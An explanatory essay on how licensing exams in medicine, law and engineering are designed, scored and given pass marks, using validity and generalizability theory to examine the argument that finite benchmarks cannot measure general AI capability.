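# Professional licensing exams as finite tests of open-ended competence, and what they show about measuring AI

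## What licensing exams certify, and the argument they are used to test

A person must pass a professional licensing exam before they can legally practise a regulated profession such as medicine, law or engineering. Regulators use these exams to protect the public from people who are not ready for the work. Each exam has a limited number of questions and takes between a few hours and a few days, but it helps decide whether someone may do work that has no such limits. A newly licensed doctor, for example, will see combinations of illness, drugs and circumstance that no exam writer foresaw.

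Researchers who measure artificial intelligence have a similar problem. People use large language models (programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions) for purposes that nobody listed in advance. Researchers test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and some argue that no benchmark can measure a system this general. Licensing is a good test of their argument because the bar exam alone is more than a century old, and researchers in medicine have compared people's exam scores with how they later practiced.

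### The exams in medicine, law and engineering

Doctors in the United States take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three parts called Steps. USMLE's *2027 Bulletin of Information* (2026) describes the format. Step 1 takes a day and has about 280 multiple-choice questions on the sciences that underlie medicine. Step 2 Clinical Knowledge takes another day and has about 316 questions on caring for patients under supervision. Step 3 covers practice without supervision, and candidates may take it only after passing Steps 1 and 2. It takes two days and has about 412 questions, plus 13 or 14 computer simulations in which the candidate manages a case as the illness develops. In total, candidates answer about 1,008 questions over four days. They take every part on a computer, as the program no longer gives a separate Clinical Skills exam. The program tells candidates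 that no single exam covers every topic in its outline, but it aims to make coverage comparable across different versions of the same Step.

Many US states examine lawyers with the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), which is prepared by a non-profit organisation, the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE). The exam takes two days. According to NCBE, it consists of a six-hour paper of 200 multiple-choice questions, six 30-minute essays, and two 90-minute performance tasks, in which candidates use a lawyer's skills on a realistic assignment. The multiple-choice questions count for 50 percent of the score, the essays for 30 and the performance tasks for 20, according to The Bar Examiner's *What Is the UBE?*. Each state or territory sets its own pass mark on the common 400-point scale, so a score that passes in one state can fail in another.

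That format is being replaced by the NextGen UBE. NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) reports that 2,640 people completed the first sitting in July 2026 and that 52 jurisdictions will have started using the exam by July 2028. Gayle and Acosta (2026) describe three sessions of three hours, each with 40 multiple-choice questions, two sets of linked questions and one performance task. The performance tasks now carry 30 percent of the score, the linked sets 21 percent and the multiple-choice questions 49 percent, according to NCBE's *What is the scoring breakdown for the NextGen UBE?*. Nobody who passed the NextGen exam has practised for more than a few months, so any evidence on how bar scores relate to legal work must come from older exams.

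Engineers take two exams, usually years apart. NCEES, the national council that runs both, describes the Fundamentals of Engineering (FE) exam in *FE Exam* as generally the first step towards a licence, meant for recent graduates and students close to finishing their degree. It has 110 questions and lasts 5 hours and 20 minutes. The Principles and Practice of Engineering (PE) exam is for engineers with at least four years of work experience. According to NCEES's *PE Exam*, it tests for a minimum level of competency in one discipline, and NCEES offers it in 27 disciplines. Doctors also take an exam after some practical training, though less of it. USMLE recommends that they take Step 3 when they have finished, or nearly finished, at least a year of training after medical school.

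### What a pass certifies

A licence is legal permission to practise. Certification marks a practitioner as qualified in a specialty, and the law usually doesn't require it. A licensed doctor, for instance, may take a further exam to become a certified cardiologist. The two can overlap. Raymond, a specialist in the design of such exams, gives the example of radiologic technologists, who pass a voluntary certification test that some states then require for a licence. The distinction still matters for evidence about doctors, because most who sit a certification exam have already passed the licensing exam. A study of their certification scores therefore mostly compares people who had already met the standard for a licence.

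A licensing exam enforces a standard of minimum competence, the lowest level of knowledge and skill that the profession judges safe in someone entering it. In *The Role of Licensure Tests*, the measurement theorist Michael Kane explains that the exam is meant to keep out new practitioners who lack a reasonable level of competence and would likely make mistakes that hurt their clients. A fail is therefore meant as evidence that a candidate lacks something necessary, while a pass means only that the exam did not reveal such a gap. *Testing Basics*, AccessLex's guide to bar-exam testing, states that the bar exam cannot realistically assess everything that entry-level practice needs, and that passing it does not by itself show that a candidate is adequately prepared.

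A profession may not have settled what minimum competence is. Despite the bar exam's age, lawyers had never agreed on an evidence-based definition, according to *Building a Better Bar*, a study that set out to supply one. Without a definition, the study points out, nobody can tell whether the exam measures the competence that law practice requires or is just an artificial barrier to entry. A bar exam of unlimited length would have the same problem, so it is separate from the worry about finite exams.

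### The unmeasurability argument

The argument that no fixed test set can measure a general AI system has four steps.

1. Researchers, buyers and regulators want to know how a general AI system performs over an open-ended range of tasks.
2. Any fixed test set is finite.
3. There is no complete list of tasks from which to sample fairly, and no assurance that success on tested tasks carries over to untested ones.
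4. So no fixed test set measures general capability.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) made an early version of this argument in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title refers to a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the world, and finds that the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They argue that benchmarks presented as measures of general ability are like that museum, because any dataset is "inherently specific, finite and contextual". Much of their evidence concerns how researchers chose what to include. The makers of GLUE, a benchmark for "general language understanding", started with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing issues and awkward formats. ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures for testing image recognition,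 took 45 percent of its images from the United States and about 1 percent from China. Broader coverage would not help, in their view, because the fault lies in presenting any dataset as independent of its context.

The facts about GLUE and ImageNet show that those particular benchmarks were poor samples, but not that a good sample is impossible. Raji and colleagues base that stronger conclusion on the general claim that no dataset is neutral or universal. Their argument is also more qualified than the four-step version. They set artificial general intelligence aside, criticize claims of general skill in areas such as vision and language, and want researchers to keep using benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks. It is not obvious whether the practice of medicine is a well-scoped task in their sense, because it has legal boundaries but the problems that arise within them can't be predicted.

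Later papers argue for the same conclusion on different grounds. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) holds that existing benchmarks, even in aggregate, cannot characterise a language model's broader capabilities, and notes that claims about reliability in real use often have no support. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) adds that general intelligence includes the ability to innovate in unanticipated ways, and that a correct answer does not reveal how the system reached it, since a guess or a shortcut can produce the same answer as understanding. If the point about shortcuts counts against AI benchmarks, it also counts against licensing exams, because an examiner who marks a medical student's multiple-choice paper cannot see whether the student reasoned or remembered.

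By 2025 other researchers were treating the problem as one of how well benchmarks are built. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They accept that a benchmark's items are a sample from a much larger possible set, which is close to the premise of the unmeasurability argument, and they find that the sampling is poor. Only 17.1 percent of the benchmarks used any random sampling, 12.3 percent relied entirely on easily available datasets, and just 53.4 percent came with any evidence that they measured what their makers claimed. Bean and colleagues recommend better sampling. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) is more ambitious and tries to measure the abilities underlying benchmark scores in order to predict how a system will perform.

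Raji also co-authored a paper that sounds much more hopeful. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can check a medical benchmark empirically, for instance by testing whether a model's accuracy on exam-style cases predicts its accuracy on similar real patients. This is consistent with the 2021 paper, because medicine is only one field, but it means that data could answer the question for medicine.

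The reply based on licensing is that human professions are open-ended too, yet we test people for them and let those who pass practise.

By itself, the reply shows only that societies rely on finite exams, and societies have relied on many things that did not work. For the reply to succeed, past exam scores must have predicted something about practice, and the exams must work for reasons that apply to machines as well as people. Alaa and colleagues doubt the second condition. Examiners refined these exams over decades by watching how humans perform on them, and Alaa and colleagues see "no compelling reason" to assume that the exams serve the same purpose for language models.

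### Validity, and Kane's chain of inferences

The dispute is about validity, which is how far evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a test score. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, quotes a definition to this effect from the professional standards that three American associations in education and psychology publish jointly. (The AI papers above mostly write "construct validity", a construct being an ability that nobody can observe directly, such as clinical reasoning.) Validity belongs to a use of a score, not to the exam itself. Evidence of it does not "travel", as *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* puts it: evidence that an exam can show whether medical students are fit to pass a paediatrics placement would not justify using the same exam to license paediatricians for independent practice. Switching from human candidates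 to AI systems is a larger change than switching from students on a placement to paediatricians seeking a licence.

Kane broke the claim behind a score into a chain of four inferences, each of which can fail separately. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) covers them in full, and *Validation of educational assessments* explains them plainly for medical teachers. For example, a candidate answers an exam question about a man with chest pain.

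*Scoring* is the step from the candidate's performance to a mark. It fails if the answer key is wrong or, for an essay, if the mark depends on who grades it.

*Generalization* means inferring, from a candidate's marks on the items asked, the score to expect on all similar items (an item is one scored question or task). The inference can be wrong if, for example, the candidate revised chest pain the night before and knows little about abdominal pain. According to *Validation of educational assessments*, the evidence that bears on this step includes how the examiners sampled their questions, how many they used and how consistent the scores are.

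*Extrapolation* is the step from expected exam performance to performance in real practice. An exam question describes a man with chest pain in a paragraph and lists possible answers. In a clinic, the doctor has neither the written description nor the list, and the man may not mention the symptom that matters.

*Decision* is the step from expected performance in practice to an action, here granting or refusing a licence. Even if the earlier steps hold, the pass mark can be too high or too low.

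Strength at one step of the argument does not make up for weakness at another. An exam with ten thousand anatomy questions would measure a candidate's knowledge of anatomy almost exactly, but it would give hardly any evidence of whether they can get a frightened patient to describe the pain.

The chain also helps show which inferences the unmeasurability argument challenges. A test's being finite is not a problem in itself, since every sample is finite. The objection that no complete list of tasks exists challenges generalization, because without a list it is unclear what the tested items are a sample of. The objection that success may not carry over beyond the test mainly challenges extrapolation. Critics of benchmarks do not always make both objections. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* grants that a model's score on a benchmark often predicts its score on similar test sets for the same task,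 so much so that a mismatch can be a sign that the test questions leaked into the model's training data. That accepts generalization for narrow tasks and leaves extrapolation in dispute.

### Three statistics

Studies of extrapolation compare exam scores with an outcome measure, which is a record of later practice such as patient deaths, supervisor ratings or discipline. They mostly use three statistics to report the comparison.

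The standard deviation describes how spread out a set of scores is. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If exam scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, about two thirds of candidates score between 400 and 600.

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measures rise and fall together. To calculate it, we express each person's two scores as standard deviations above or below the mean, multiply them, and average the products. If exam scores and supervisor ratings correlate at 0.3, candidates who score one standard deviation above the mean on the exam tend to get ratings about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean.

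An odds ratio compares how likely an event is in two groups. A group's odds are the number of people who experience the event divided by the number who do not, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. Suppose a bar authority later disciplines 5 of every 100 lawyers with high exam scores and 10 of every 100 with low scores. The odds are 5/95 and 10/90, so the odds ratio is about 0.47. If the authority instead disciplined 5 and 10 of every 10,000, the odds ratio would be nearly the same, about 0.5, even though the difference between the groups would fall from 5 in 100 to 5 in 10,000.

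## How a profession is turned into an exam with a pass mark

The practice of law is too open-ended to examine in full, so the makers of a licensing exam start by writing a description of the work that is short enough to test. They then choose questions and set a pass mark to fit that description. The bar exam is a good example because NCBE has just rebuilt it from scratch and published much of its reasoning.

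### Surveying the work

The description usually comes from a practice analysis, a survey of what practitioners do, how often and with what consequences. NCBE's *Phase 2 Report of the Testing Task Force* covers the survey that lawyers answered for the NextGen exam between August and October 2019. NCBE compiled a list of items for them to rate from an earlier survey, job advertisements, a federal database of occupations and published studies of legal skills. Three focus groups of lawyers then revised the list. The final survey had 179 tasks, 77 areas of knowledge, 36 skills and personal qualities, and 24 kinds of software.

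Respondents rated each task for frequency, from 0 (not applicable) to 4 (weekly), and for criticality, from 0 to 3, where 3 meant that doing the task well was essential to the lawyer's practice. To keep the survey manageable, NCBE gave each person only one of four sections, chosen at random.

14,846 lawyers took part. Only 3,153 were newly licensed, which NCBE defines as having held a licence for three years or less. The rest had worked with or supervised new lawyers, and rated what they had seen those lawyers do. The United States has no central register of practising lawyers, so NCBE couldn't draw a random sample and instead invited anyone eligible to answer.

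The two groups ranked the tasks by frequency in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.97. But for the average task, 52 percent of new lawyers reported doing it, while 66 percent of experienced lawyers reported that new lawyers did. NCBE suggests that some supervisors overestimate what new lawyers do, or that some new lawyers had not yet encountered the rarer tasks. Neither group could correct an omission from the list, because they rated only the tasks on it.

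General activities such as identifying the issues in a client's matter and researching case law ranked highest, with at least 90 percent of new lawyers doing them. Drafting constitutional amendments and representing clients who challenge a conviction after trial ranked lowest. NCBE then considered a task for the exam only if at least half of either group reported that new lawyers did it. This rule removed 46 of the 179 tasks. It cut 14 of the 123 general and courtroom tasks but 32 of the 56 tasks in business transactions and regulation.

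An average over all lawyers also depends on how many work in each specialty. Responding to a demand for arbitration narrowly missed the cutoff, at 48 percent overall, but the figure was 76 percent among employment lawyers and 22 percent among criminal lawyers, the largest group in the survey. NCBE noticed this and argued that such tasks might still belong on the exam. Even with these percentages, someone has to decide whether a general licence should cover work that is routine in one specialty and much less common in another.

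### From ratings to an exam outline

The exam outline is the published plan that gives each subject and skill its share of the exam. One simple way to turn survey ratings into shares is to multiply each task area's average frequency by its average criticality. Suppose a survey covers three task areas and the exam has 200 items.

| Task area | Frequency (0–4) | Criticality (0–3) | Product | Share | Items |
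|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 3.6 | 2.5 | 9.0 | 45% | 90 |
| Advising clients | 3.2 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 40% | 80 |
| Emergency court orders | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15% | 30 |

Emergency orders get the fewest items even though they have the highest possible criticality. If the exam makers added the two ratings instead of multiplying them, the shares would be 77, 72 and 51 items. The survey answers are the same either way, so the difference comes from how much the exam makers think a rare emergency should count compared with everyday work.

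According to NCBE's *Final Report of the Testing Task Force*, two committees of bar officials, law teachers and practitioners applied their own judgment, rather than a formula, to the survey data. Their work led to an outline with eight subjects: civil procedure, contracts, evidence, torts, business associations, constitutional law, criminal law and real property. NCBE's *The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) states that the standalone multiple-choice questions cover these in roughly equal proportions, which works out to about 15 of the 120 questions each. Yet lawyers had rated civil procedure second in importance among all 77 areas of knowledge, while real property was not in the top ten. The ratings seem to have influenced the choice of subjects more than the number of questions on each.

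The outline also names seven skills: legal research, legal writing, issue spotting and analysis, investigation and evaluation, client counselling, negotiation and dispute resolution, and managing the client relationship. The emphasis on clients and negotiation addresses an old complaint. *Validity, Competence, and the Bar Exam* (2017) argued that the existing exam tested too much and too little, because candidates memorised hundreds of rules they would never use and could become lawyers without knowing how to interview a client or negotiate. However, the new exam tests these skills on a computer. A counselling question gives candidates facts about a client and asks for short written answers and multiple-choice selections, so they show that they know what to ask or advise without having to do it in person.

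NCBE shortened the bar exam from twelve hours to nine and cut some subjects. Family law is missing from the subject list until July 2028, according to NCBE (2026). Wills and trusts are not on it at all, which drew objections from lawyers in Pennsylvania. In NCBE's survey, only 35 percent of all respondents reported that new lawyers drafted wills and similar documents, but 68 percent of family lawyers did. NCBE cited the higher figure in its survey report as a reason to include the task.

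*Building a Better Bar* had recommended avoiding multiple-choice questions, arguing that they bear little resemblance to how lawyers think. NCBE kept them for nearly half the score because short questions can cover many topics in the time available and make it easier to compare results from one sitting to the next. So the format reflects what can be scored consistently as well as what lawyers do.

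NCBE defines the exam's target as the ability to apply legal principles through lawyering skills "under standardized, time-bound conditions", in the first three years of practice. A licence lasts much longer than three years, and lawyers do not serve clients under standardized conditions.

### Writing, testing and equating the questions

Item writers work from templates. Each template fixes the skill, the permitted areas of law, the form of the answer, the scoring, and whether candidates must recall the law or are given it with the question. Writers can then change the facts of the case while keeping the demands similar.

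NCBE tried out the new questions in stages. More than 4,000 students and recent graduates answered sample questions in January 2024, over 2,000 took a full-length prototype that October, and 1,512 began a rehearsal in January 2026. The live exam also includes unscored trial items, which look like the scored ones, so candidates put the same effort into them.

Analysts use trial answers to measure how hard each item is. In the 2026 rehearsal, between 21 and 88 percent of candidates answered each single-answer multiple-choice question correctly. Analysts also check whether candidates who get an item right tend to do well on the rest of the exam. For the same type of question, the correlation between the two averaged 0.24. Finally, they compare candidates from different groups who have similar overall scores, to find items that are unexpectedly hard for one group. NCBE found few such items when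 it compared men and women, but it had too few candidates to make the comparison by race.

These checks can catch an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key, but they can't show that the exam as a whole tests the wrong things, because they use the exam itself as the standard. If most questions tested memory and one tested negotiating skill, the negotiation question might look faulty.

Scores on written answers also depend on the graders. Two people grade each answer separately, and if their scores differ by more than a set tolerance, the answer is reviewed. On the performance tasks, graders agreed within the tolerance 95 percent of the time in the prototype but 77 percent in the rehearsal. NCBE still describes agreement as strong, and agreement on the other written formats improved. Teams that met regularly to discuss their grading did better than those that did not.

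Each sitting needs new questions, and some sets will be harder than others. Equating adjusts the scores so that candidates are not disadvantaged by sitting a harder version. Suppose the July and February exams share 40 items, and both groups of candidates average 28 correct on them, so the groups look equally able. On the remaining 80 items, July's candidates average 52 and February's 48. This suggests February's items were about four points harder, so about four points are added to the February candidates' scores. If the February group had also done worse on the shared items, examiners would attribute some of the gap to lower ability.

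In practice NCBE uses the Rasch model, which puts the ability of candidates and the difficulty of items on one scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A candidate whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of getting it right. If the candidate's ability is one unit higher, the chance is about 73 percent. Once analysts know the difficulty of the shared items, they can place new items and new candidates on the same scale. This keeps a score's meaning the same from one sitting to the next, but someone must still decide which score is high enough to pass.

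### Setting the pass mark

Most of the work of setting a pass mark goes into imagining someone who only just deserves a licence. In the Angoff method, named after the measurement researcher William Angoff, judges estimate for each item the chance that such a candidate would answer correctly. The exam makers average the estimates for each item and add up the averages. Here are three judges and five items:

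| Item | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Total | 3.30 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.10 |

The judges expect a barely competent candidate to get 3.1 items right, so a candidate needs four to pass, since marks are whole numbers. On a 200-item exam with the same averages, the pass mark would be 124. Judge A alone would have set it at 132 and Judge B at 120. Because judges differ like this, panels usually have many more than three members.

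In May 2025, 84 lawyers, judges, law teachers and admissions officials met to help set a passing standard for the NextGen exam. Schwartz (2025), who directs NCBE's work on test measurement, describes the process. The group first agreed that a "minimally qualified candidate" knows the core concepts, spots significant issues, does basic research and writes at a functional level, but may still need guidance in complex analysis and professional judgment. The licence, however, generally lets a new lawyer practise alone. For the multiple-choice questions, the group made Angoff estimates, discussed them and estimated again. For the written questions, they read real answers and picked two that seemed just good enough. If graders had given those answers a 3 and a 4, the threshold fell between 3 and 4.

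On the last day the panel used the Hofstee method, in which judges state the ranges of pass marks and failure rates they would find acceptable. NCBE treats the exam's standard as absolute, with no quota of passes, but this step lets the expected number of failures influence where the standard is set. Schwartz reports that the three methods gave closely matching results. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the same people made all three sets of judgments and had reviewed the earlier results before starting the last set.

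NCBE combined the panel's work with a study of people who had taken both exams, and in November 2025 it recommended a pass mark between 610 and 620 on the new scale of 500 to 750. NCBE's *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* (2025) matches this range point for point to the old pass marks, so 260 becomes 610 and 270 becomes 620. The recommended range therefore runs from the equivalent of the lowest pass mark the states already used to the equivalent of the highest.

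Because of this disagreement, a candidate who scored 265 on the old exam in July 2026 passed in Minnesota, Utah or Indiana but failed in New York or Texas, according to the pass marks in NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026). Washington State lowered its mark from 266 to 260, and FindLaw reports that the change was retroactive, so people who had fallen short as far back as 2020 could reapply. Oregon set its NextGen pass mark at 615 for July 2026 and 620 after that, according to NCBE's *NextGen UBE Minimum Passing Scores*. California has long had its own pass mark and will keep an equivalent standard when it adopts the new exam in 2028.

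A pass mark is partly a decision about how much risk to accept. A state short of lawyers may reasonably accept a higher risk of licensing a weak one, so two states can agree about what a candidate knows and still disagree about whether to license them.

Candidates for the NextGen bar exam also pass or fail on one combined score, and they receive no separate results for sections or question types (The Bar Examiner, 2026). Strong multiple-choice answers can make up for poor work on the client tasks, so a pass doesn't show that someone reached a minimum level in each skill.

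### False passes and false fails

Someone who took many equivalent versions of an exam would not get the same score each time. Their true score is the average over those versions, and the standard error of measurement is the typical distance between a single score and that average. In the January 2026 rehearsal, NCBE estimated this error at about 11.5 points, slightly more than the ten-point range of recommended pass marks.

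Suppose the pass mark is 610 and measurement errors follow a bell curve. A candidate with a true score of 616 should pass but will fail about 30 percent of the time, and one with a true score of 604 should fail but will pass about as often. If the second candidate takes the exam three times, the chance of passing at least once is about 66 percent. Wrong results are rare far from the pass mark. A candidate with a true score of 633 fails only about 2 percent of the time. NCBE did not estimate the error separately for scores near the pass mark, so these figures use the average error for the whole scale.

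A higher pass mark lets through fewer unqualified candidates but fails more qualified ones. Many candidates score close to the pass mark, so small changes to it matter. Among those who took the 2024 prototype, 65.5 percent would have passed at 610 and 52.9 percent at 620. More or better questions can reduce both kinds of error, but they won't catch a candidate who can't deal with clients yet would pass every version of the exam.

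### The first sitting of the NextGen exam

In the January rehearsal, NCBE deliberately cut internet connections and power without losing any answers, and more than 99 percent of candidates finished. It declared the exam ready in May 2026. At the first real sitting in July, network problems disrupted sites in Maryland, Missouri and Washington. NCBE reports that most were resolved, but at a convention centre in Yakima, Washington, 647 people could not take the exam, and the state bar cancelled it.

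The Washington State Bar Association (WSBA) announced a make-up exam for September 1 and 2, and 171 candidates took it, according to Hill (2026) in *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund*. Others could choose admission to practice without taking the exam. The WSBA promised a full independent review in its *July Bar Exam Update* (2026). Hill attributes the failure to hardware and configuration at the site, so it is not evidence about whether the questions measure legal competence. The court's remedy may be more informative, because Washington will have a group of lawyers who entered practice without passing the exam their classmates elsewhere took. But those lawyers chose that route, so any comparison of their later records will be hard to interpret.

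Pass rates are the only early results. Among the larger states that used the new exam, Connecticut, Maryland and Missouri kept their old standard under NCBE's conversion, while Idaho and Oregon lowered theirs.

| State | July 2025 pass mark | July 2025 pass rate | July 2026 pass mark (old equivalent) | July 2026 pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 266 | 58% | 616 (266) | 63% |
| Maryland | 266 | 63% | 616 (266) | 69% |
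| Missouri | 260 | 79% | 610 (260) | 77% |
| Idaho | 270 | 81% | 616 (266) | 80% |
| Oregon | 270 | 75% | 615 (265) | 80% |

The national average on the multiple-choice test that other states still use fell from 142.4 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026, according to NCBE's *News & Resources*. Given that drop, the rises in Connecticut and Maryland might mean that the new pass mark is slightly easier to reach than the old one. They might also reflect stronger candidates, and Connecticut's rise could be chance, since fewer than 450 people took the exam there in each year.

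In the January rehearsal, by contrast, people who had scored at an old pass mark tended to score below its supposed equivalent on the new exam, suggesting that the new standard was harsher. NCBE attributed the lower scores to low effort, since the rehearsal did not count. The July results fit that explanation better than they fit a harsher standard.

### What the description leaves out

The unmeasurability argument assumes there is no complete list of tasks to sample from. Lawyers have no such list either. NCBE's survey avoided this problem by using broad categories such as "identify issues in client matter", which covers an unlimited number of possible clients. An exam maker can write questions for a category like that without listing everything in it. But the exam then represents the categories and the weights people gave them, so anything this description misses is also missing from the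 exam, however well the later steps are done.

The exam leaves out some qualities because they are hard to test. Integrity and honesty were among the five highest-rated of the 36 skills and qualities in the survey. The list included nearly all of the 26 lawyering skills that the researchers Shultz and Zedeck had identified earlier. NCBE accepted that these qualities matter but warned that some are hard to teach and even harder to score reliably. States look into applicants' character separately. The exam's outline favours what a candidate can show in writing within a few hours, so a high rating from practitioners is not enough to get a quality onto the exam.

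The 50 percent cutoff excludes rare work. Few new lawyers ever represent a prisoner who is challenging a conviction, so that task fell well below the cutoff, although a mistake could mean years in prison for the client. A survey can at least record that such work exists, but nobody can rate the frequency of a situation that has not arisen yet. New situations are a large part of what makes a profession open-ended, and the exam can test them only indirectly, by giving candidates unfamiliar facts and materials and seeing how they cope.

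The description of the job also goes out of date. NCBE finished a job analysis in 2012, but The Bar Examiner explained that the profession had changed enough by 2018, when NCBE's task force began work, to need another. Lawyers answered the new survey in 2019, and the first candidates took the resulting exam almost seven years later. The survey closed three years before ChatGPT was released, so respondents could not report how often new lawyers check drafts written by chatbots.

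## How a sample of questions supports a claim about questions not asked

An exam asks only a tiny share of the questions that would fit its outline. Kane's generalization step uses a candidate's performance on those questions to infer how they would do on the rest. It relies on the same statistics as an opinion poll, where a sample of a given size can describe a large country about as accurately as a small one.

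### Why the size of the domain hardly matters

Imagine an examiner who can draw items at random from every question that a profession's work might raise. A candidate would answer a proportion p of all these questions correctly. Each item drawn then has a probability p of earning the mark, and the mark (1 or 0) has a variance of p(1 − p), variance being the square of the standard deviation. Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the candidate's score is

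SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a candidate who gets 70 percent of 200 items right, the standard error of the score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. To halve the error, the examiner needs four times as many items.

The formula assumes an infinite domain, so the domain's size doesn't appear in it. A finite domain makes the error slightly smaller, because the sample covers part of it. The error would be 2.9 points with 1,000 possible questions and 3.2 with 10,000, which is the same to one decimal place as with no limit. So an unlimited range of tasks is not by itself an obstacle to measurement.

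However, the score estimates an average. Suppose one question in every thousand concerns a particular emergency, and the candidate would get all of those wrong. A random sample of 200 questions has an 82 percent chance of containing none of them, and getting them wrong would barely lower the candidate's average. Examiners who care about rare emergencies have to include them deliberately, as they do when they give weight in the exam outline to how critical a topic is.

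### What the items are a sample of

Writers compose licensing questions to fit the categories in the exam's outline rather than drawing them at random from practice, so nothing in the process gives every situation in practice a known chance of becoming a question. The categories themselves aren't the problem, because drawing questions at random within each category would usually give slightly less error than drawing them at random from all categories together.

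Adding more items of the same kind does not correct for the work an exam leaves out. Suppose an exam covers two thirds of a lawyer's work and omits the rest, such as dealing with clients in person. A candidate who would score 70 percent on the covered part and 40 percent on the omitted part would score 60 percent on the whole job. With 200 items, the estimate from the exam would be about 70 percent, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. Increasing the number of items to 20,000 would reduce the standard error to 0.3 points, but the estimate would still be about 70 percent.

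In 1963 the psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues reinterpreted reliability, the consistency of scores, as how well one can generalize from an observation to a "universe" of observations. Their method of estimating this assumes that the observation was drawn at random from that universe. Brennan (1992) stresses in *Generalizability Theory* that the investigator decides what belongs in the universe. One investigator might accept only college instructors with doctorates as essay graders, while another might want high school teachers. Neither is wrong, but a result for one universe may be of little use to someone interested in the other.

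A licensing exam score most easily supports a claim about how the candidate would do on other questions that the same writers could have produced under the same outline and checks. There is no limit to the number of such questions, and those on any one exam are plausibly close to a random sample of them. Any claim about how the candidate would perform in a clinic or a courtroom also requires extrapolating from exam questions to practice.

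### Splitting up the variation in scores

An error of three points is small if candidates range from 40 to 90 percent, but large if nearly all of them would score between 68 and 72. Generalizability theory, which grew out of Cronbach's work, compares the error with the real differences between people. In the simplest case, where every candidate answers the same items, it splits each mark into four parts:

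X = μ + ν_p + ν_i + ν_pi

Here X is person p's mark on item i, and μ is the average mark over all people and all items. ν_p is how far this person's average lies above or below μ, and ν_i is how much easier or harder this item is than average. ν_pi is whatever remains, such as a candidate's unusual strength on one topic. It also includes luck and lapses of attention, because the candidate answers each item only once.

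Over many people and items, these last three terms have variances σ²_p, σ²_i and σ²_pi. The reliability of an exam with n items is then

Eρ² = σ²_p / (σ²_p + σ²_pi / n)

This figure, the generalizability coefficient, runs from 0 to 1 and roughly equals the expected correlation between candidates' scores on two exams of n items from the same universe. It omits the item variance σ²_i because all the candidates face the same items, so differences in item difficulty do not affect their ranking. But a licence depends on a pass mark, and an unusually hard set of items can push a candidate below it. For decisions based on a pass mark, Brennan gives a stricter index that adds σ²_i / n to the denominator. Equating removes much of this extra error.

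For essays, the error variance needs another term for the graders. In an invented example of Brennan's, the variance between people is 0.25, the person-by-essay variance is 0.15, the person-by-grader variance is 0.04, and the remainder is 0.12. With three essays and two graders, the error variance is 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6, or 0.09, and the reliability is 0.25/0.34, about 0.74. Doubling the number of graders raises it to 0.78. Doubling the number of essays instead takes the same number of readings but raises it to 0.82, because people's results vary more from essay to essay than from grader to grader.

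Adding more essays would not reduce the 0.04/2 term, so with two graders this exam's reliability can never exceed about 0.93. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found the same kind of ceiling in AI benchmarks that use one language model to grade the answers of others. On MT-Bench, a well-known set of conversation prompts, reliability with a single grader drawn from six current models could not exceed 0.798, however many prompts it graded.

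### Case specificity

The person-by-item term turned out to be very large in medicine, which surprised the people who found it. In the 1970s, researchers at Michigan State University and McMaster University studied how good doctors reason. The Michigan State work appeared as Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka's *Medical Problem Solving* (1978). According to Servant-Miklos's *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* (2018), Elstein and Shulman hoped to demonstrate general methods of medical problem solving that did not depend on knowing about the particular problem. They borrowed the idea from psychologists who saw the mind as a general problem solver, rather like a computer.

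*Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) describes studies in which doctors and students examined actors playing patients. At Michigan State they thought aloud as they worked, and at McMaster they explained their thinking afterwards while watching a recording. They all worked in much the same way, forming a few possible diagnoses within minutes and then gathering information to test them. The experts had no more hypotheses than the novices and were no quicker to form them, but their hypotheses were better. Success on one problem was also a poor guide to success on the next, with correlations typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

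Elstein called this "content specificity" because the obvious explanation was that each problem requires different knowledge. A more neutral name is "case specificity". McMaster's medical school nevertheless rebuilt its curriculum around problem-solving skills between 1977 and 1984. Servant-Miklos reports that the school abandoned this approach in 1993, after large numbers of its students failed the national medical exam.

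Knowledge does not fully explain why performance varies from one problem to another. *Knowledge and clinical problem‐solving* (Norman, Tugwell and colleagues, 1985) tested that explanation with simulated patients, but the question stayed open for decades. Gruppen's review of the later evidence, in *Clinical Reasoning*, reports little consistency even between problems with the same diagnosis. An experiment described in *Understanding context specificity* (2020) points to one reason. Physicians did worse on a case of angina, a heart condition, when the researchers added contextual factors that are typical of ordinary practice but usually missing from written questions.

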